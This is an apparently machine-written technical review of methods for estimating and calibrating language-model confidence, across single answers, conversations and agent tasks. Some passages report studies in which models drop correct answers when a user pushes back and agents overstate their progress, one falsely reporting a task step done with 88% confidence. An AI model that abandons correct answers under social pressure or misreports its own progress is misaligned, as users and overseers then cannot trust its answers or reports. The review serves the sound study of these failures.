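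Avg-Conf's ECE has two values here because the printed mean is 0.148, but the six results listed beside it average 0.115. The printed variance fits the higher mean, so one of the six results is probably wrong. If so, Avg-Conf was less well calibrated than simple agreement, whereas the lower mean would make it slightly better.

### Averaging the two signals

A weighted average of agreement and stated confidence has stronger support from newer models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested it on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. Their score is

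$$\lambda \cdot \text{agreement} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{mean stated confidence in the majority group}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example above scores $(0.80 + 0.86)/2 = 0.83$. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tasks.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
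| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, equally weighted | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both, equally weighted | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either one alone. This matters for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens per sample. Law was again an exception. There, the combined score reached 0.654 with two samples, below the 0.668 for agreement alone with eight. With eight samples, the combined score reached only 0.681.

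The exact weight hardly affected AUROC as long as both signals had some weight, probably because agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1. If stated confidences all lie between 0.8 and 1, any agreement weight $\lambda$ above about 0.29 ranks every question with matching answers above every question with conflicting ones. Stated confidence then only decides the order within each group.

The weight may matter more for calibration, which Del and colleagues didn't measure. In the misinformation study by Rivera and colleagues, the best weight for the sample score was 0.9.

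### BSDetector

Chen and Mueller (2024) describe a more elaborate combination, BSDetector, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*. It scores the main response in two parts without changing it.

**Observed consistency** compares the main response with five samples at temperature 1. The prompt for the samples, unlike the original one, tells the model to reason step by step. An NLI classifier estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the main response, in both orders, and $s_i$ is 1 minus the average. Because the classifier can be unreliable for one-word answers, the method also records whether the two answers match exactly, with $r_i$ equal to 1 or 0:

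$$o_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha) r_i$$

The average of the $o_i$ is the consistency score $O$.

**Self-reflection** uses two more prompts. One shows the question with a "proposed answer", and the other asks whether the model is "really sure". Both offer the choices correct (1), incorrect (0) and "I am not sure" (0.5), and $S$ is the average of the two scores. Chen and Mueller chose these options because models asked for a score from 0 to 100 nearly always gave one above 90.

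The final confidence is

$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta) S$$

Chen and Mueller's first version (2023) gives the weights $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.7$. Suppose four of five samples match the main response exactly, with $s_i = 1$, and the fifth doesn't match, with $s_i = 0.1$. Then $O = (4 + 0.08)/5 = 0.816$. If the model answers "correct" and then "I am not sure", $S = 0.75$ and the confidence is $0.7 \times 0.816 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.80$.

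A sample that gives the same answer in different words gets at most 0.8, so free-form answers tend to score lower than option letters. The paper recommends a larger $\beta$ for models with reliable self-reflection, but a larger $\beta$ gives self-reflection less weight in the formula. The formula is therefore a better guide than this advice for adjusting the weights.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 on two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a set of common-sense questions (CSQA) and TriviaQA.

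| Dataset | Ordinary samples only | Self-reflection only | BSDetector | BSDetector without step-by-step samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.837 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 | 0.882 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.665 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 | 0.792 |

BSDetector was clearly best, partly because it combines two signals and partly because it samples answers with a step-by-step instruction. On GSM8K, removing that instruction lowered its AUROC almost to that of self-reflection alone. GPT-3.5 solved 47% of these problems with the ordinary prompt and 71% with step-by-step reasoning, so BSDetector was comparing a quick answer with more careful ones. The gain from sampling would probably be smaller if the main response already used reasoning.

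The comparison method also needs to suit the type of answer. On CSQA, measuring how much text the two answers share gave an AUROC of 0.857, better than BSDetector's 0.769. On TriviaQA, where answers are free-form, the same measure reached only 0.650. The full BSDetector method takes eight model calls, including the main response.

### Turning the samples into answer options

Instead of calculating a score from the samples, a pipeline can show them to the model and ask which answer is right. Cao and colleagues do this in four steps:

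1. The model writes the main response at temperature 0 and then eight samples at temperature 0.5.
2. An NLI classifier groups the answers by meaning.
3. Each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, with "None of the above" added at the end.
4. The same model reads the question, and the probability it gives to the main response's option letter is the confidence.

For the birthplace question, the options would be Chicago, New York and "None of the above". If the model gives the letter for Chicago a probability of 0.7, the confidence is 0.7. Without grouping, "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" would be separate options and might get 0.35 each.

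The method reduces to P(True) when there is only one answer to judge. The table compares the versions on Qwen2.5-32B, one of seven open models in the study.

| Method | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 8 samples | 0.940 | 0.850 |
| Full method, 2 samples | 0.933 | 0.840 |
| Without grouping, 8 samples | 0.874 | 0.741 |
| P(True), no samples | 0.890 | 0.785 |
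| Semantic entropy, 4 samples | 0.826 | 0.779 |

For this model, showing ungrouped samples was worse than showing none. The full method did better than P(True) on all seven models and was also better calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, its Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.117 for P(True) and 0.120 for semantic entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reversing the options usually changed AUROC by less than 0.01, but it lowered AUROC by 0.024 for one Gemma model on Natural Questions.

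The method needs token probabilities. Someone without them could count repeated replies instead, as with P(True), but Cao and colleagues didn't test this. At least four of their seven models were base models without chat training, so the scores may be less well calibrated on a chat model.

### From a score to a probability

A combined score is still a raw score, so the last step is to calibrate it on graded answers from the same pipeline.

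Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compares several ways of doing this. Two of them first convert the score $c$ to log-odds, $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, and then use the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to convert the result back:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right) \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \hat{c} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

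Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75. Platt scaling adds a second fitted parameter, and with $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1.5$ it turns the same score into 0.40.

The extra parameter matters for very overconfident models because no positive temperature can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If a model always states confidence above 50% but gets only 25% of questions right, its ECE will stay above 0.25 at any temperature. Shen found that 8 of 22 combinations of model and dataset reached this kind of limit.

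The table shows four of the combinations. ARC is a set of school science questions, and each fit used 200 graded answers.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
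| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling almost eliminated Gemma 3 1B's calibration error, but the model's scores were still nearly useless for finding wrong answers. Platt scaling and temperature scaling both keep the scores in the same order, as long as the slope $a$ is positive, so AUROC stays the same. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which would turn a score of 0.90 into something between 0.55 and 0.61. This brought average confidence closer to accuracy but left the ranking poor.

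Improving the ranking of answers requires new information. A logistic regression that takes both agreement and stated confidence as inputs can reorder answers because it learns how much weight to give each signal, while calibrating either signal alone leaves the order unchanged.

A unanimous vote gives an agreement share of 1, which has infinite log-odds. Capping shares at 0.99 avoids this problem. With five samples, only six shares are possible, so histogram binning with one bin per share is simpler.

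The fitted curve applies only to the model and kind of question it was fitted on. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC, which left its scores almost unchanged, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and dataset where temperature scaling could work, the mean ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each dataset, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination.

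## How to read confidence asked for repeatedly in a conversation or long task

When a user or program asks a model for its confidence several times, the score usually changes. The cause may be new evidence, such as a clue from the user or a test result. But later prompts are also longer, contain the model's earlier answers and come closer to the end of the exchange. Any of these differences can change the score without relevant new evidence, so a rise from 60% to 80% doesn't by itself mean the answer is better supported.

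### Useful and useless clues

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave four open models clues one at a time to separate the effect of evidence on confidence from the effect of the conversation getting longer. In 20Q, the clues are yes-or-no facts about a hidden thing, and in GUESS they describe a hidden city. GRACE and TrickMe are quiz questions whose clues become easier. After each clue, the model guessed the answer, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess using stated confidence, agreement among samples, P(True) and a new measure, P(Sufficient).

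P(Sufficient) is the probability that the model chooses "Yes" when asked whether the clues are enough to show that its guess is the only correct answer. If the clues describe a tropical, inland city in Southeast Asia, the answer could be "Bogor" or "Vientiane", so the score should be low even if the guess happens to be right.

The study's calibration error, InfoECE, groups answers by how much of the dialogue has passed, not by confidence. It then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. The study measures trend with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of turns in which confidence rises minus the share in which it falls. Confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 over three successive turns give two rising pairs and one falling pair, so $\tau = 1/3$. The table gives both measures, multiplied by 100, for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

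| Method | Error, cities (Llama / Qwen) | Error, GRACE quiz (Llama / Qwen) | Trend, cities (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 65.5 / 67.0 | 39.1 / 43.2 | 16.9 / 52.8 |
| Sample agreement | 56.9 / 68.9 | 15.9 / 32.4 | 2.6 / 12.5 |
| P(True) | 80.0 / 57.6 | 37.0 / 31.9 | 3.3 / 54.9 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 / 28.3 | 11.5 / 32.9 | 81.5 / 83.8 |

P(Sufficient) was clearly best on cities, where fewer than a fifth of the guesses were right and the other methods gave confidence scores that were far too high. On the quiz, it helped Llama but not Qwen. The city test favours it, because the researchers kept only dialogues that ended when a model had guessed correctly and judged that no other answer fitted. InfoECE compares averages, so it can't show whether a method separates right from wrong guesses at the same turn. The paper's appendix gives an error of 34.7 for Llama 70B on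 cities and 3.8 for the 8B model, almost the reverse of the main results, so one set of labels may be swapped.

P(Sufficient) suits problems where the answer follows from information in the conversation. A question about an octahedron's vertices supplies no such information, so a model that takes the sufficiency question literally should reply "No" even when its answer about the octahedron is right.

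The researchers then replaced the latest clue with a *placebo hint*, such as the fact that people live in the city. The table shows the average change in confidence across the four models, in percentage points, after a real clue and after a placebo.

| Method | Cities, real clue | Cities, placebo | 20Q, real clue | 20Q, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | +2.4 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
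| Sample agreement | +9.8 | −1.8 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| P(True) | +14.1 | +5.6 | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| P(Sufficient) | +3.6 | −10.7 | +12.5 | −3.9 |

On cities, a placebo raised P(True) by 40% as much as a real clue did. Stated confidence hardly changed on average after placebos, but it hardly changed after real clues either. P(Sufficient) had the widest gap between its responses to real clues and placebos, 14 points on cities and 16 on 20Q. A useless hint leaves the evidence unchanged, so the ideal change is zero. The fall in P(Sufficient) after a placebo is therefore an error, although Zhang and colleagues count it as a strength. It is a safer error than a rise would be.

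Confidence may also fail to rise because the model's guess keeps changing. For Llama 70B on cities, the trend in sample agreement was 2.6 for the current guess but 62.8 for the true answer. Users who don't know the true answer can instead pick one candidate and score it at every turn.

### What a follow-up message changes

Users also challenge answers, agree with them and suggest their own. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the act of challenging an answer from the content the user supplied. In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. Each follow-up message then came after the same first answers.

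| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again (*persist*) | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement (*confirm*) | 2 | 8 |
| Challenge with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Challenge with the right answer (*correct*) | 65 | 15 |
| Right answer, no challenge | 57 | 10 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer (*persuade*) | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong answer, no challenge | 1 | 77 |

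Supplying the right answer corrected most errors, with or without a challenge. Tran concludes that the supplied answer matters, not the challenge. That is true of correcting errors, but more than half of the right answers were lost when a challenge offered no alternative.

Asking again, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of the 81 wrong answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of the questions it had answered incorrectly, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly.

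Tran also measured how three kinds of confidence changed on the same transcripts. Likelihood here is an average of the model's probabilities for the tokens in its answer. Accuracy before the follow-up was 59.5%.

| Follow-up | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persist* | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| *Confirm* | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
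| *Persuade* | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| *Correct* | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

The measures changed in different ways. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points while stated confidence fell. P(True) barely changed on average, but it rose by 0.15 on corrected answers and fell by 0.41 on right answers that the model abandoned. Tran argues that the measures can't all be estimates of one underlying belief, which fits Kumaran's suggestion that stated confidence reflects commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

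The exact pattern is specific to this model. For example, Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages. The disagreement between measures is the more general finding.

Persuasion also affects calibration. After *persuade*, ECE improved from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, worsened from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood, and stayed near 0.2 for P(True). The improvement for stated confidence is misleading because the model was already underconfident. Its average stated confidence was 28% when its accuracy was 59%, and 10% when its accuracy was 44%. P(True) was the most useful measure after persuasion, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for stated confidence and 0.63 for likelihood.

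Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, found that persuasion had the opposite effect on stated confidence, raising its ECE from 0.44 to 0.58 with the same model and dataset. The two studies used different messages and confidence prompts, so the direction of the effect may depend on wording. Likelihood became less well calibrated in both studies. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood rose.

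### One conversation, three scores

Suppose a model is trying to identify a city and gives these invented confidences:

| Turn | New information | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inland, tropical, in Southeast Asia | Vientiane | 55% |
| 2 | Has roads, shops and schools | Vientiane | 70% |
| 3 | Has a botanical garden founded in 1817 | Bogor | 80% |

The second message is consistent with every candidate answer, so the 15-point rise in confidence isn't evidence for Vientiane. The third score isn't a 10-point increase on the second because it measures confidence in a different answer.

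To see what the garden clue contributed, we can ask about Bogor in three new sessions, each containing the clues available at that turn. Suppose Bogor scores 15% at the first turn, 25% after the useless message and 80% after the garden clue. The useless message added 10 points, and the garden clue appears to have added 55. To check how many of those 55 points any extra message would have added, we replace the garden clue with another useless fact. If Bogor then scores 30%, about 50 of the 55 points came from the clue.

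The 80% still needs calibrating on other third-turn answers. If the user had written "I think it's Bogor" instead of giving a clue, the switch would mainly show that the model had adopted the suggestion, and the next step would be to check that suggestion against a source.

### Step-by-step confidence in a research agent

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a search engine. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that plans a report, researches each section and writes the result. Its research model repeatedly reasons, searches and reads, updating a confidence score as it goes. A trained part of the network produces this score, which should reflect how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, not the chance that the final answer is right.

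On a set of difficult search questions, the model had a normalized ECE of 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. The researchers couldn't measure calibration for whole reports because open-ended reports have no reference answers.

In one published example, an agent researching the principles of the investor Duan Yongping repeatedly scored its confidence, apparently out of 10. Its first search result listed three rules: don't sell short, don't borrow, and don't invest in what you don't understand. When the agent opened that page, it found only the same sentence, yet its score rose from 3 to 8. The score fell to 5 after a second search, then rose to 6 when the agent opened another page that only repeated the search result. At most, the two pages confirmed that the search engine had quoted them correctly, so the rises look more like placebo effects than responses to new evidence.

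A user may want one score for the whole run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes using the last score, the average or the minimum, which are 6, 5.5 and 3 in this example. The minimum makes sense if one bad step ruins the task, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents can retry a failed tool call or change their plan. Well-calibrated scores for single steps therefore may not combine into a well-calibrated score for the task.

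### Before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, to estimate the chance of success at several points in 100 difficult programming tasks. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
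|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After finishing | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After finishing, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

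Estimates fell during the work, then jumped when the estimating agent saw a finished patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the fall lowered the ECE from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checks during the task, but the AUROC stayed at 0.53. Confidence dropped by similar amounts for successes and failures, so the agent looked better calibrated without becoming better at spotting failures.

A plausible patch can also hide a problem that was visible earlier. Before starting one task, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than those from ordinary reviews for all three models, but with only 100 tasks the differences weren't statistically significant.

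Telling the reviewer to find bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad patches, and recalibration could have done the same. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches, but the difference was not significant.

Confidence can rise during a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used an easier set of programming tasks and asked the agent doing each task, after every tool call, how likely it was to succeed. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at predicting success after finishing than after the first step.

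Newer models still misjudge their progress. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5 versions, on 100 simulated household tasks. Late in a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. One agent dropped some bread, took its empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence.

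Such mistakes also affect forecasts. When a model's forecast stayed the same, its confidence in it rose on average after a false report of progress, though less than after a true one. Even so, confidence in reports of current progress was informative for most models. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.93 for GPT-6.1 Terra.

However, an AUROC that pools all the steps of many attempts can be misleading. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, notes that a step's score may rank well because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because of where the step falls in the attempt. In his test on text-based household tasks, about 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts ran much longer. Giving earlier steps higher scores therefore predicted success better than the agent's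 stated confidence did. Within the first three steps, scoring by position did no better than chance, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69.

Anyone with logs of past runs can apply the same check by comparing confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task and step number. This removes the effects of task difficulty and position in the run.

Hathidara also trained the agent to match its confidence to the eventual outcome. The AUROC for the first three steps rose to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the training reward. Most of the gain came from the agent recognizing earlier which tasks it would fail. The agent didn't become detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although training improved this in the early steps of a second text game.

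## When a high score does not mean a correct answer

The consistency checks described so far rely on the assumption that a model's false statements vary from sample to sample, and the prompts for stated confidence on the assumption that the reply estimates the chance of being correct. Recent studies have found many exceptions to the first assumption and a more basic problem with the second.

### Errors that every sample repeats

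One question in Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant, has a fever and joint pain, and is being tested for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin. It kept choosing tetracycline when Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, shuffled the answer options. Tetracyclines are a standard treatment for Lyme disease in other adults, so the model may have learned a real association that doesn't apply to this patient. The base version also answered wrongly, but it switched between answers. Comparing answers would therefore have exposed the base model's error but not the Instruct model's.

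Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*. They count an error as self-consistent when 15 samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning as the wrong main response. A single sample with a different meaning makes the error inconsistent, so a higher temperature would probably reduce the number of self-consistent errors.

The table shows how well several methods distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. Each score is the average AUROC over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

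| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, as the definition of these errors almost guarantees. When all samples agree on an error, its entropy is 0, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. P(True) also did worse on these errors than on others but stayed above chance, so questioning the model about its answer can expose some errors that sampling misses.

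A second model helped because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

### How common these errors are

Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and repeats the same error in every sample on 6 of them. A larger model gets only 12 wrong, but also repeats the same error in every sample on 6. Although the larger model is more accurate, a consistency check can't detect 50% of its errors, compared with 20% of the small model's.

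*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier work had not measured what share of wrong answers had high agreement. We can estimate that share from the figures Ding (2026) reports for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. Graduate students drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. In the table, the main response is the most common answer, and the last column is calculated from the other columns.

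| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Accuracy on those | Share of all errors found there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 58% | 59% | 72% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% | 71% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions, this time recording the versions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more often than GPT-4.1 mini's without being more accurate.

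Newer models are much more accurate, but their remaining errors are also consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the US law school admission test. Frontier models gave the same answer five times out of five on 89% to 97% of questions, compared with 35% to 45% for small models. When a frontier model was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. On 1,037 questions, majority voting corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. A unanimous answer from a frontier model is still very likely to be right, because the model makes so few errors.

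Reasoning seems to contribute to this pattern. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, that chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three of four wrong samples give 12 and the other gives 15, $C = (3 \times 2)/(4 \times 3) = 0.5$. Reasoning raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 0.13. It also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half the samples right, from 37% to 14%. The models therefore made fewer errors, but their errors were harder to detect by comparing samples.

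Rewording the question, as SAC3 does, can expose errors that recur when a model is asked the same question in the same words. Rewording may become less effective as models grow, since *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that larger Qwen 3 models changed their answers less often when researchers paraphrased the question.

A model may also repeat an error even though it can give the right answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that three open models had answered correctly in six out of six attempts, and then changed the prompt. With some prompts, they simply told the model to be truthful. The models then got 3% to 14% of the questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the arctic fox. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. The high-certainty errors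 were more consistent across prompts than the others, so rewording the prompt is less likely to expose them.

### Whether detectors find errors or inconsistency

Ganesh and colleagues separate correctness from consistency by asking the same multiple-choice question in several forms. In most tests, they shuffle the options or the worked examples in the prompt. A question's consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen forms lead to the same answer. If nine of ten forms lead to the same answer, the score is about 0.8, which just meets their threshold for a consistent answer. They sort answers into three groups: consistently right, consistently wrong, and random. The random group includes answers that happened to be right with the original prompt.

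Models with similar accuracy can differ in how often the prompt changes their answers. On Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat scored 34.8% and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 34.6%, but Llama 2 changed its answer to 61% of the questions depending on the prompt, while Llama 3 did so for only 31%.

The type of question also matters. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, were consistent. This agrees with *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA.

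Ganesh and colleagues tested four hallucination detectors on three datasets, comparing average scores across 16 models. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and between right and wrong answers in 6. Their adaptation of SelfCheckGPT separated right from wrong answers on two of the three datasets. They conclude that hallucination detectors "detect consistency, not correctness", but their results support the weaker claim that these detectors are more closely tied to consistency than to correctness. Consistency is still often a useful sign of correctness.

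Consistency is a poor basis for choosing between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying medical concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their scores on medical benchmarks. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the model was vulnerable.

### Correct answers that disagree

Low agreement can also be misleading. Grouping samples by meaning accounts for paraphrases, but it doesn't help when a question has several different correct answers.

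Suppose someone asks a model to name a moon of Jupiter. The main response is Io, and five samples give Europa, Ganymede, Io, Callisto and Europa. All are correct, but the agreement score for Io is only 0.2. Semantic grouping correctly keeps the four moons separate, so the entropy is high.

A better comparison would check whether a sample contradicts the main response, rather than whether it gives the same answer. "Europa is a moon of Jupiter" doesn't contradict "Io is a moon of Jupiter". The user could also make the question more specific, such as by asking for Jupiter's largest moon. Disagreement would then be better evidence of an error, because that question has only one right answer.

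### What stated confidence predicts

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence measures the chance of being right or the model's tendency to stand by its answer. The experiment had two phases:

1. The model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. The prompts didn't mention that it would later have a chance to withdraw the answer.
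2. The model saw its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or abstain. If it committed, a fictitious user would see the answer. If it abstained, the response would become "I don't know".

The first test used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, all without reasoning. They answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran compared two kinds of stated confidence, a choice of ten labelled levels and a number from 0 to 100, with the calibrated probability of the chosen option's letter. For each measure, he calculated

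$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC for the later decision} - \text{AUROC for correctness}$$

If a measure ranks an answer the model keeps above one it withdraws 75% of the time, but ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten levels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
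| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

(The median for the 0–100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which gave a score of 100 more than 98% of the time.)

In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence predicted the model's later decision better than it predicted correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. The pattern remained when Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from the second prompt.

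### Could abstaining simply be a threshold?

The gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model forms a rough estimate of its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 70%. The estimate would predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if it were only slightly better than chance at identifying correct answers.

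To test this explanation, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence. He removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict, leaving a *residual*. If stated confidence were only this evidence plus random reporting noise, the residual should predict neither correctness nor the decision. He also removed from token probability the part that stated confidence could predict. The table gives the median AUROC across the eight combinations of model and dataset, using the ten-level scale.

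| What remains | Correctness | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain still predicted the decision, but it had no consistent relationship with correctness. This counts against the idea that stated confidence is only a noisy report of the evidence in the token probabilities.

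One version of the threshold explanation is still possible, though. A model might make a single flawed estimate and use it for both the confidence rating and the later decision. The flaw would then predict the decision but not correctness, as the residual did. The experiment can't easily distinguish such a flaw from a separate tendency to commit. Either way, once token probability was known, these models' stated confidence gave little or no extra help in finding wrong answers.

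This comparison only partly holds for reasoning models. Kumaran tested four of them on up to four benchmarks each, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of 0.16. But in four of the seven combinations where both measures were available, stated confidence was better than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The text a reasoning model writes before its final answer often already determines that answer, so the probability of the answer token contains less information about the model's doubt.

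The prompt also included the reasoning both when the model rated its confidence and when it made its decision. A persuasive but wrong argument could therefore have raised the rating and led the model to keep its answer.

### Evidence from inside the model

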